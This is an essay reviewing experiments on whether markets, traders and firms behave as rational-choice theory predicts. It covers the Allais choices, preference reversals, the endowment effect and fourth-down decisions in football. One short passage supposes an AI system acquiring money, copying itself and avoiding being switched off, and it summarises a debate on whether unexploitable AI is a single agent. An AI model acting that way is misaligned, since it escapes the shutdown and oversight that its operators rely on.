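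Fehr and Tyran tested this with groups of four people, each of whom set a price for a firm. Halfway through, the experimenters told everyone that they were cutting the amount of money in the game by two thirds. The cut lowered the correct average price from 18 to 6 without changing what anyone could earn in real terms. In the experiment where prices were complements, players adjusted quickly if their tables showed real earnings. If the tables showed earnings in the game's money, which fell along with prices, players lowered their prices slowly and lost about half of their income in the meantime.

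Most players didn't seem to be confused about money themselves. When the experimenters replaced the other three players with computers that always responded optimally, people lowered their prices quickly with either kind of table. In the human groups, many players apparently kept their prices high because they expected others to.

In a later experiment, Fehr and Tyran compared complements with substitutes directly. They first calculated how long prices would take to adjust if all four players expected last period's average price to continue, which was 12 periods in either case. If one player were rational and correctly predicted what the other three would do, adjustment would take 11 periods under complements but only 2 under substitutes.

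The players did even better under substitutes, where about 70% of them went straight to the new correct price. The published version of the study, Fehr and Tyran (2008), *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, confirms that their expectations were also more accurate than under complements. Fehr and Tyran think this is because a mistake costs more when rational players do something very different from the crowd. If they are right, how rational people are depends partly on how much they gain from being rational.

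The size of the difference is less certain. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that some numbers in the players' tables stood out more in one version of the game than in the other. Changing this reduced the difference in initial price movements by 59%.

Mistakes can also have a permanent effect. Fehr and Tyran ran another game in which prices could settle at either of two levels, one of which gave everybody higher real earnings. When the payoff tables showed earnings in the game's money rather than in real terms, groups drifted to the worse level. Several players tried to lead their group to the better level by charging very low prices, but this was expensive and they gave up.

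Rational traders in financial markets can offset other people's mistakes through arbitrage, but they can also add to them. A rational trader who expects an overpriced share to rise further before it falls has a reason to buy it. Hoare's, an English bank, knew that shares were overvalued during the South Sea bubble of 1720 and bought them anyway. Fehr and Tyran report that it earned more in two years of trading during the bubble than in the previous twenty years.

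Rational traders can offset the others only if there are enough of them. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that he knows is empty. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but 70–80% of people refuse to switch. Kluger and Wyatt had groups of six trade assets that worked like the contestant's door. An asset that came with the right to switch was worth twice as much as one without it. Prices were usually about right if at least two of the six traders understood the problem, but only a quarter of the groups had that many.

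### Who stays out of the market

People who misunderstand a problem distort market prices less if they know they might be wrong and bet little. *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) tested this with 15 problems that people often get wrong. After each problem, some participants joined a group of ten and bet up to 100 points on their own answer. The market price of the correct answer was its share of all the points bet.

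If three people in a group of ten are right and everyone bets the same amount, the price of the right answer is 0.30. Across all the problems, people who were right bet about 65 points on average, and those who were wrong bet about 47. Bets of those sizes would raise the price to 0.37, which is better than a simple count of the answers, but most of the points would still be on wrong answers.

The market's effect differed greatly between problems. People who underestimated how fast savings grow with compound interest tended to be less sure of their answers and bet less, so the market corrected much of the error. It did little to correct base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is when judging evidence for it), because people who made this mistake were about as confident as those who didn't. In a problem about bidding for a company of unknown value, people who were wrong bet more than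 those who were right, so the market made the result worse.

Enke and colleagues got similar results when groups voted on an answer or bid in an auction for a bonus that depended on being right. The more closely confidence tracked accuracy on a problem, the more all three methods improved the result. Confidence measured in one set of people predicted the average improvement in others with a correlation of 0.76. How confident people were overall mattered much less. People were overconfident on average in all 15 problems, but if everyone overbids by the same amount, the same people still win the auction.

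The experiment gives good reason not to assume that a market will filter out a mistake just because some traders know better. A panel of 38 researchers, mostly behavioral economists, overestimated how much the auctions would help. But the experiment doesn't show that markets reduce a bias only when the people who have it are less confident. It deliberately left out arbitrage, learning and the gradual losses of people who bet badly, any of which might correct a confident mistake.

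### Situations and minds

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in 1994 that rational-choice theory works best where people have little choice. A firm with many competitors has to keep its costs down or close, so economists can predict much of what it does from the state of the market. A shopper faces no such pressure and can buy foolishly for years, so the theory predicts her behavior less well. Satz and Ferejohn saw a similar contrast between political parties, which have to win elections to survive, and voters, who don't. On their view, the theory often describes situations more than minds. An economist who says that a firm wants profit is describing what the firm's position requires, which may not match what anyone in the firm is thinking.

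Becker's random shoppers are an extreme case, since their budgets alone produce the orderly result. But philosophers who regard utility as a real state of mind think Satz and Ferejohn leave too much psychology out of the explanation. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, for example, compare preferences to electrons, which physicists treat as real although nobody can observe them directly. Competition affects what a firm does partly because its managers notice it and want to stay in business. Two firms in the same position may also act differently because their managers have different beliefs. And if a firm becomes a monopoly, its position no longer determines what it must do, so predictions have to rely on what its managers want.

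Both views imply that a theory's success under tight constraints is a poor guide to how well it will do without them. This matters for AI because the systems people worry about most would have unusually many options. An AI system that can acquire money, copy itself and avoid being switched off is much less constrained than a wheat farmer, so its behavior depends much more on its goals.

### Whether a market is an agent

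A market can look rational even when its traders are irrational, and the reverse can also happen. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Nate Soares have debated whether a market of rational traders itself acts like a rational agent.

In a simplified version of their example, Alice and Bob own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them. Alice wants to hold two thirds of her wealth in peppers, and Bob wants to hold two thirds of his in mushrooms. A mushroom costs about half a pepper if Alice owns nearly everything, and about two peppers if Bob does. An outsider who offers one pepper for a mushroom will therefore find a seller if Alice is rich but not if Bob is. The total amounts of peppers and mushrooms are the same in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on those totals can describe the market's choices.

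Still, nobody can use this market as a money pump. Every trade needs the consent of the people it affects, so no series of trades can leave Alice or Bob worse off by their own standards.

Soares replied that the market might have preferences about who owns what, not just about the totals. Wentworth answered that the market would still pass up gains. Suppose an outsider offers two deals. In the first, Alice gives up one pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms. In the second, Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first deal and Bob refuses the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing. A single agent who owned all the goods would have taken both deals.

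Wentworth thought competition removes systems that others can pump for money but puts much less pressure on systems to take every guaranteed gain. Soares thought capable traders would find a way to take those gains. For example, Alice and Bob could accept both deals, and Alice could then give Bob one of her extra peppers, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Wentworth came to agree about markets of highly intelligent traders but remained unsure about markets of weaker traders. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps.

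Soares also pointed out that his argument about AI runs in only one direction. He claims that a sufficiently good optimizer will leave no mistakes for us to exploit. A market that isn't an agent doesn't contradict this, but it does mean we can't infer that an AI system is an agent with a single goal just because nobody can find a way to exploit it. The system might still be more like a market of competing parts.

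The success of rational-choice theory in markets is therefore weak evidence about a single powerful agent, though it may be more relevant to markets made of many AI agents. Suppose we replace the 10,000 random tea and coffee shoppers with one random shopper who has all their money, $600,000 a month. On average, she buys as much of each drink as they did together. But at $2 a packet she may buy anything from no tea to 300,000 packets, and when the price rises to $3, there is a one in three chance that she will buy more tea than before.

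## Mistakes in individual choice, and what experience, stakes and exploitation do to them

When we predict what a single shopper will do, we can't rely on her mistakes being averaged out across many people. Economists who defend rational-choice theory for individuals usually reply that people outside the laboratory get practice, have more at stake and lose money if they stay inconsistent. Others think people would correct their mistakes if somebody pointed them out. Experimenters have tested all four remedies, and some work much better than others.

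The mistakes discussed here are anomalies, meaning regular, repeatable departures from the rational-choice prediction. In an anomaly, most people who depart from the theory do so in the same direction. Slips such as pressing the wrong button are not anomalies, because they go in every direction.

### Three anomalies

Maurice Allais devised his pair of choices in the early 1950s. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described giving a version of these choices to 72 people. The amounts were imaginary and in Israeli pounds, and a typical Israeli family then lived on about 3,000 pounds a month. The mistake is easiest to see if we picture a draw from 100 numbered tickets. People chose between A and B, and then between C and D.

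| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| B | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 | 18% |
| C | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 17% |
| D | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 83% |

A and B pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and so do C and D, so only the first 34 tickets can matter to either choice. On those tickets A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. The independence axiom therefore requires anyone who picks A over B to pick C over D, but most people picked A and D. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If we set the utility of getting nothing at zero, picking A means that 0.34 times the utility of 2,400 is larger than 0.33 times the utility of 2,500, and picking D means that it is smaller.

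Preference reversal is an inconsistency between what people choose and what they will pay. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets in which one was likely to win a little and the other had a smaller chance of winning more. In a typical pair, the safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier bet had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both were worth about $3.85 on average. Participants chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

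The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to disprove the finding that people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, as Thaler and the economist Alex Imas recount in Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better* (2025). Grether and Plott listed the other explanations they could think of, such as a lack of real money, and in 1979 reported experiments designed to rule them out. When participants played for imaginary money, those who chose the safer bet priced the other one higher 56% of the time. The reversals persisted with real money, at 70%. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at 11% with imaginary money and 13% with real money.

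If the prices reflect their true preferences, these people prefer the riskier bet to, say, $5, prefer $5 to the safer bet, and prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, which violates transitivity. But the prices may not express the same preferences as the choices, in which case people have violated a more basic assumption, that their preferences don't depend on how we ask about them. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman devised a test to separate the two explanations. They attributed only about a tenth of reversals to preferences that really were intransitive and about two thirds to overpricing of the riskier bet. This fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward too little.

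The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would have paid for it. Kahneman, Thaler and the economist Jack Knetsch gave 22 mugs to a random half of 44 students at Cornell University and then opened a market. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half of the 22 students who liked them most should have started without one, so about 11 mugs should have changed hands. No more than four did in any of the four rounds of trading. The typical owner wanted $5.25, while the typical buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. This doesn't violate any of the four axioms of expected utility, since a mug one owns could count as a different good from a mug one might buy. But it contradicts the usual assumption that a person's ranking of goods doesn't depend on which of them she already has.

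### Taking money from inconsistent people

Preference reversal makes a person vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose a participant prices the riskier bet at $7 and the safer one at $4, but prefers the safer one when she has to choose. The experimenter sells her the riskier bet for $7, lets her swap it for the safer one, and buys that back for $4. She has agreed to every trade and ends up with neither bet and $3 less than she started with.

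In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) did this to people repeatedly, and the reversals stopped after about three rounds of losses. In an earlier experiment by the accounting researchers Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien, participants went on reversing about as often, but the gaps between the prices shrank, so each reversal cost less.

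Markets can have a similar effect even if nobody tries to exploit anyone. In Cox and Grether (1993), *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, people priced bets by bidding against one another in auctions and saw the result each time. After five repetitions of a sealed-bid auction, their bids generally agreed with their choices, and the reversals that remained went about equally in both directions. Grether thus helped show both that real money doesn't remove the anomaly and that repeated auctions can.

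It is less clear what people learn from this. They may discover what the bets are worth to them, or they may only learn which prices keep them out of trouble. The economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden have proposed that bidders in repeated auctions move their bids toward the last price they saw, an effect they called shaping. Shaping would make people's bids more alike, and so remove anomalies, without revealing any existing preference. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) examines the question for both reversals and the endowment effect. The distinction matters for predicting a person's next choice, because prices copied from one market give no guidance about a good that has no market yet.

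### Practice at trading

The economist John List tested the endowment effect on people who trade for pleasure or for a living. At a sports-card show in Florida, he gave 148 people one of two baseball souvenirs, chosen at random, for filling in a survey. The souvenirs were a ticket stub from a game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke a record and a certificate marking Nolan Ryan's 300th win. He then offered to swap each person's souvenir for the other one. If ownership made no difference, about half of them should have accepted.

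| Group | Share who swapped |
|---|---|
| Dealers | about 45% |
| Other visitors who traded often | 47% |
| Other visitors who traded rarely | 7% |

The dealers are weak evidence against the endowment effect, because a dealer thinks of a souvenir as stock. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had already said that the effect should not apply to goods people hold to resell. The second row is stronger evidence, because most of those visitors collected for themselves.

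People who mind parting with things may also avoid trading, so experienced traders might show a smaller endowment effect even if practice had changed nothing. List's 2003 paper therefore included an experiment to separate experience from self-selection, and he concluded that experience itself played a significant role. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard later suggested what the experience might do. Before offering people a swap, they put them through several rounds of trading. Some people were free to refuse these trades, and others had to trade or lose what they had. Only those who had been free to refuse still showed an endowment effect afterwards. On this account, inexperienced people refuse swaps partly because they are afraid of trading itself, and they lose that fear once they have had to trade.

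Practice can also weaken the Allais pattern, but it has to include seeing the results. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker had people face such choices many times. Their choices moved toward expected utility when they played out each gamble immediately, but much less when they could only think the problems over repeatedly. People rarely get this much practice outside a laboratory, and they seldom face the same decision twice where the theory would be most useful, such as in choosing a career or deciding whether to have an operation.

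### Larger stakes

Economists have often suspected that people get laboratory questions wrong because the answers don't matter to them. Thinking takes effort, and it would be rational not to bother for a dollar. If that is the reason, their mistakes should disappear when a lot of money is at stake.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes a long way. Some students got nothing for a correct answer, some could earn a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn 100 times as much, which was more than a month's income. The questions covered four well-known errors:

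- base-rate neglect;
- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate;
- failure of contingent thinking, in which people don't work out what would follow if something were true;
- reliance on an intuitive answer that is wrong.

The students clearly cared about the money, since they spent 40% longer on the questions when the stakes were highest. But their answers improved only slightly or not at all, and no error came close to disappearing. The largest gains came from students who relied less on their first intuition. This makes sense, because extra effort lets people check a first answer they distrust, but it doesn't teach them a method they never learned, such as how to use base rates.

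The experiment tested reasoning, where there is a right answer. For choices between gambles, the evidence on the effect of money is mixed. Thaler and Imas know of no published laboratory finding overturned just by raising the stakes, say from $10 to $100, and report that higher stakes often make anomalies bigger. Grether and Plott's reversals became more common with real money. But in 2022 Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments on the Allais choices and found that the pattern is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. Experimenters can rarely afford large prizes, so when they switch to real money they usually shrink the prizes too, and it is hard to tell which change weakened the pattern.

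### Showing people the rule they broke

Leonard Savage, whose axioms extended expected utility to unknown probabilities, made the inconsistent pair of choices himself when Allais gave him the problem. He then drew up a table of numbered tickets like the one above, saw that his two choices conflicted, and changed one of them, which he described as correcting an error. If most people would do the same, the anomaly is evidence that the axiom is hard to apply, and the axiom still stands as an ideal.

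Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they would make Savage's correction. They first explained six axioms and asked participants whether they wanted each one used to make choices for them. To check whether participants would accept any rule, they also offered the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed axioms about 10% of the time.

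Participants then chose between gambles that had led people to break the axioms in earlier experiments. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it as often as those who had not. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their choices, and let them change the choices, give up the axiom or leave both as they were. All of these decisions could affect their pay. The table shows what they did about violations of four of the axioms.

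| Axiom | Changed the choices to fit | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Pick a gamble that has better odds of every prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Across all six axioms, participants changed their choices in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck read this as evidence that violations are often mistakes by the participants' own standards.

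Their result for independence is weaker than it looks. They repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. Among those who had accepted independence and then broken it, 31% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 24% gave it up. Among the smaller number who had accepted the reverse of independence, the figures were 31% and 22%, so people were as willing to change their choices to fit a senseless rule as a sensible one. People with above-average scores on a test of careful thinking gave up independence about as often as they changed their choices to fit it, while low scorers mostly deferred to it.

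Two follow-ups from 2026 also narrow the conclusion. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the axiom in the first row of the table. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found that people regard violations as mistakes only for that axiom and for transitivity. They found no such evidence for independence, and suggest that people may not understand how they broke the more demanding axioms, even after an explanation.

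Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought that the silly reversed rules had made the real ones look good by comparison. They left those rules out, and used gambles that give people a reason to break an axiom. One of their pairs looked like this:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
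| Second gamble pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9, against 38% for the second, so it is better if only the prizes and their odds matter. But someone who takes it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that she would have had €30 with the second. When Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offered 90 people a similar pair, in pounds and with prizes a third as large, 42% chose the second.

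With gambles of this kind, Herweg and colleagues found that about 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and rejected the axiom. They could classify about half of the participants, and 52% of those intentionally broke at least one axiom. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity.

People therefore correct a violation that is pointed out to them when they had no reason for it. A participant who picks A from three options, then B when only A and B are offered, usually can't say why, and she corrects her choice. Someone who wants to avoid regret has a reason, and she will keep her choice after the violation is explained. An economist who thinks regret is a bad reason still can't predict that she will change her choice.

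### Are the risk anomalies tastes or miscalculations?

The anomalies have held up well. For their 2025 book *The Winner's Curse*, the source of their article, Thaler and Imas reran most of the main experiments behind findings that Thaler first collected decades ago. Loss aversion, the endowment effect and many others replicated, though their size varies a good deal between settings. Inter Press Service's *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) describes a larger check on Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions, in which more than 4,000 people in 19 countries answered nearly all of them the same way as the original participants. The endowment effect has been the most disputed of the three. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs after thoroughly training people in how the pricing worked.

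Economists now argue mostly about whether the anomalies are preferences or mistakes. If people overvalue long shots because they like them, more brainpower would not change their choices, but it probably would if they overvalue them because they can't work out what a gamble is worth.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, found a way to separate the two. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty, and participants would get the contents of one box at random. He then showed the same people the same boxes but told them they would get the average of all 100. This "mirror" of the gamble pays $22.50 for certain, so no attitude to risk can justify valuing it at anything else.

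People undervalued this mirror much as they undervalued the gamble, and they also overvalued mirrors of long shots. The pattern of over- and undervaluing that prospect theory describes was about 97% as strong for the mirrors as for the gambles, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed the pattern strongly in one task tended to show it in the other (correlation 0.62). A pure theory of risk attitudes predicts the pattern for gambles but not for mirrors, and only 14% of participants behaved that way. Oprea concluded that these anomalies are largely errors caused by the difficulty of valuing the gambles.

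In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025), Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues attribute Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the typical participant valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave answers such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

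Simonsohn also pointed out that careless answers can produce the same pattern. The correct value for a 10% chance of $25 is $2.50, close to the bottom of a scale that runs up to $25, so people who answer at random will usually be too high. They will usually be too low for a 90% chance, because the correct value is near the top of the scale. Their answers will then look as if they overvalue long shots and undervalue near-certainties.

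Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that the result for the careful quarter depends on using the median. That group's average valuations of the mirrors still erred in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between the two tasks remained strong. He also objected that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them. This is a fair defense of the participants, but his first point relies partly on averages, which a minority of random answers distorts more than it distorts medians.

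A later and larger study mostly supports the critics. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people, partly on a relative of the Allais choices called the common ratio effect. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, although independence requires choosing the same prize both times. The experiments included risky choices of this kind and riskless copies of them, and carefully checked who understood that the copies involved no risk. Among people who understood, the effect was strong for the risky choices and much weaker for the riskless ones.

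Many people who break independence therefore seem to put a special value on certainty, and the violations are probably not just arithmetic mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues do not claim that all such choices are sound, because their tests for misunderstanding missed many of the plain errors people made in the riskless tasks. Oprea's experiment is still good evidence that some people make prospect-theory mistakes when there is no risk.

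### How far a correction spreads

A remedy for mistakes is much more valuable if it also improves choices in other tasks. *Rationality Spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001) tested whether exploitation does this. Participants chose and priced two sets of bets side by side. One set was for money, and after several rounds the experimenters began to money-pump anyone who made a preference reversal. The other set was for hypothetical environmental prizes, and mistakes there were never exploited. Reversals became rarer in both sets. This was mostly because people lowered their price for the riskier bet, rather than changing which bet they preferred, so they were correcting the overpricing that causes most reversals.

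However, the lesson only had to carry over to different prizes, in the same task and the same session. List found a similar transfer in a 2004 study of more than 375 people at card shows. This time he gave them mugs or chocolate bars, which nobody came there to trade. Inexperienced visitors kept whatever they had received, while experienced ones swapped about as readily as the standard theory predicts. Their experience with cards had made them more willing to trade other goods too, but the task was still a swap at a card show.

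Michael Haigh and List tested professional traders on a different task. They recruited 54 from the Chicago Board of Trade, along with 64 students, to test for myopic loss aversion, the combination of disliking losses and checking results often enough to see many of them. In each of nine rounds, people could bet up to 100 units. They had a one in three chance of winning two and a half times their bet and otherwise lost it, so a bet gained a sixth of its size on average. Someone who checks after every round has a 67% chance of seeing a loss each time. Over three rounds, the chance of being behind is only 30%, because a single win more than covers two losses.

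Some participants bet and saw the result every round, and others did so only once every three rounds.

| Group | Average bet, results every round | Average bet, results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students | about 51 | about 62 |
| Professional traders | about 45 | about 75 |

How often people saw results mattered to both groups, and far more to the professionals, although it should hardly matter to someone maximizing expected utility over such small sums. In 2016 Francis Larson, List and Robert Metcalfe reported a field experiment that found the same habit in professional traders at work. The traders invested about a third more in risky assets when they saw prices less often, and made over 50% more profit.

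These traders had years of practice, large stakes and competitors trying to take their money, and many of them had probably lost any reluctance to part with what they owned. The difference may be how easily they could learn from their losses. A participant in Chu and Chu's experiment loses $3 within a minute and can see which of her prices caused it. A trader who bets too little because he watches the screen all day never sees the money he would have made, and he takes each loss he does see as a reason for caution. Practice and exploitation correct a mistake when the person making it can trace the loss back to it, but a much more expensive mistake can last a whole career if he can't see what it costs him.

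## Whether competing firms maximize profit

A firm should be better than a single trader at correcting its mistakes, because it can hire analysts, copy its rivals and fire people who keep getting things wrong. If it does none of this, it may lose its customers or its owners.

Simon complained that nobody can check whether a firm maximizes profit without knowing which decisions would have done so. Economists can more easily test the weaker prediction that firms in a competitive industry soon adopt any improvement that is large, cheap and visible. An improvement is large if it would noticeably raise profit, cheap if the gain clearly exceeds the full cost of making the change, and visible if the firm could discover it from information it has or could buy. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects very capable AI systems to adopt all such improvements, doesn't think corporations do.

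### Fourth down

In American football, the team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to move it ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. A team that is still short on fourth down usually kicks. It can punt, which gives the opponent the ball much farther back, or try for a field goal worth three points if it is close enough. It can also "go for it" and use the last attempt to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the opponent takes over from there.

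Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, chose this decision because conditions strongly favor good choices. Teams care a great deal about winning, and the decision seems to affect their profit only through winning. Head coaches earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth of the jobs changed hands annually. Coaches also face the decision many times a season and can watch what other coaches do.

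Romer used records of 732 games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many points having the ball is worth at each place on the field. The value of a position is the points the team scores next plus the value of the situation that follows, or minus that value if the opponent then has the ball. Each value depends on the others, so he estimated them all together. A new set of downs is worth −1.6 points on a team's own 1-yard line, where the opponent is more likely to score next, and 5.55 points on the opponent's 1-yard line.

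He then compared kicking with going for it. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so he estimated their chances of success from third-down plays. He used only the first quarter of each game, when teams don't yet need to adjust their play to the score or the clock.

Suppose a team is two yards from the opponent's goal. A field goal is almost certain to earn three points, while trying for a touchdown has about a three in seven chance of earning seven. Both are worth about three points on average. But a failed touchdown attempt leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal, while a team that scores has to kick the ball away, and the opponent starts from a much better position. Trying for the touchdown raises the chance of winning the game by about 3 percentage points, and would be the better choice even if it worked only 18% of the time. Teams in Romer's sample faced this decision nine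 times and chose the field goal every time.

Across the whole field, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average. They went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where kicking was better. Romer estimated that going for it more often throughout the game would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

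Coaches know things that the averages leave out, such as who is injured, but this doesn't justify the kicking. When teams went for it, they did no better than average, and they should have done better if coaches were going for it only when their chances were unusually good. A dislike of risk can't justify it either. Since a team can only win or lose, even a coach who hates losing should maximize the chance of winning.

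Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, found a more serious problem with research of this kind. Official records round distances, so a team with two inches to go and a team with 71 inches to go are both recorded as having "one yard" to go. Among teams in that category, those that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards and those that kicked needed 0.98, so the teams that kicked would have succeeded less often if they had gone for it. When Lopez used exact distances from tracking data, the estimated gain from bolder play in 2017–2019 fell from 0.35 wins a season to 0.22. Romer's estimates are probably less affected, because teams nearly always try to advance the ball on third down, whatever the distance.

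Romer also proposed a test based on what coaches did in the future. If they kicked because they or the fans disliked risk, they would keep kicking, but if they were trying to win and doing it badly, better data and analysis would gradually change how they played.

Teams did change how they played, but slowly. Virgil Carter and Robert Machol had already advised them to be bolder in 1978, and in 2006 an article in ESPN magazine used Romer's paper as its main example of football people resisting a useful idea. According to *NFL's best fourth-down decision-makers*, on the league's website, teams in 2017 went for it in 31% of the cases that strongly favored doing so, and in 2020 they did in 53%. PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports that the average team made a record 30.75 attempts in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier, though the season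 is now a game longer.

This supports the view that coaches had been making a mistake, though they haven't completely corrected it, at least on the evidence up to 2022. Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, found that coaches took more risks over time but usually still fewer than a win-probability model recommended. One exception was teams in the opponent's half with less than a 5% chance of winning, which had little left to lose and took about as many risks as the model recommended.

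### Shops, power plants and textile mills

Retail chains make pricing decisions constantly and have detailed sales records to learn from. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains still charge almost the same prices in all their stores, although the stores' customers and competitors differ widely. They estimated how strongly customers in different stores react to prices, and calculated from this that the median chain was giving up $16 million of profit a year by not varying its prices more.

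To see where the lost profit comes from, suppose an item costs a chain $2. In one store, sales fall by about 2% when the price rises by 1%, and in another they fall by about 3%. These percentages are the price elasticities, and the most profitable price is

price = cost × elasticity / (elasticity − 1)

This gives a price of $4 in the first store and $3 in the second. If the chain charges $3.50 in both and sells 100 items in each, it makes a profit of $300. If it charged $4 and $3 instead, it would make about $312.

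Electricity companies in Texas differ greatly in how well they set prices. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) studied an auction where companies offer to produce more or less power than they had scheduled the day before. They had data on each company's production costs, so they could compare its bids with the bids that would have earned it the most profit. Some companies, mostly small, asked such high prices that their cheap plants often stood idle while more expensive plants ran. Size was the best predictor of how well a company anticipated its rivals, though its managers' education also mattered. If the weakest bidders had been as good as the median, the market would have been 9–16% more efficient.

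The studies of football, shops and electricity all compare firms with an ideal that a researcher calculated, and the calculation could be wrong. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?*, avoided this problem by running an experiment in 17 Indian textile firms between 2008 and 2011. They gave randomly chosen plants free consulting on standard management practices, and gave comparison plants only a diagnosis of their problems. The consulting raised productivity by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received it had opened more plants.

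Innovation Growth Lab reports that quality defects fell by about a third and annual profit rose by about $325,000. At the consultants' normal price of about $250,000, the advice would have paid for itself within a year. Firms that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings.

### Hidden costs and small losses

Defenders of profit maximization often reply that researchers have overlooked a cost. Lopez's work shows that this reply can be partly right, and it may be right about retail chains too. People in the industry told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that chains worried about their brand image, and a chain that charges the same price everywhere may also avoid expensive local price wars. But the same people often mentioned managers' inertia, which is harder to count as a cost.

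*Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier study of Texas, found that neither the cost of adjusting production, nor limits on transmission, nor collusion could explain the small companies' bids. However, bidding well is expensive. Hortaçsu and colleagues compare a company with about 18,000 megawatts of capacity to one with about 500. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year and better bidding earns an extra $20 a year for each megawatt, hiring the specialist would bring in $360,000 a year for the large company but only $10,000 for the small one.

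So the improvement isn't cheap for the small company, and bidding badly may be its most profitable option. This is consistent with the prediction about cheap improvements, but an economist who assumed that every company bids like an expert would still get the small companies' bids wrong.

Hidden costs are least convincing as an explanation in India, because profit rose at the firms that made the changes. But the owners could not have been sure beforehand that profit would rise, and a consultant's fee of $250,000 is a lot to risk.

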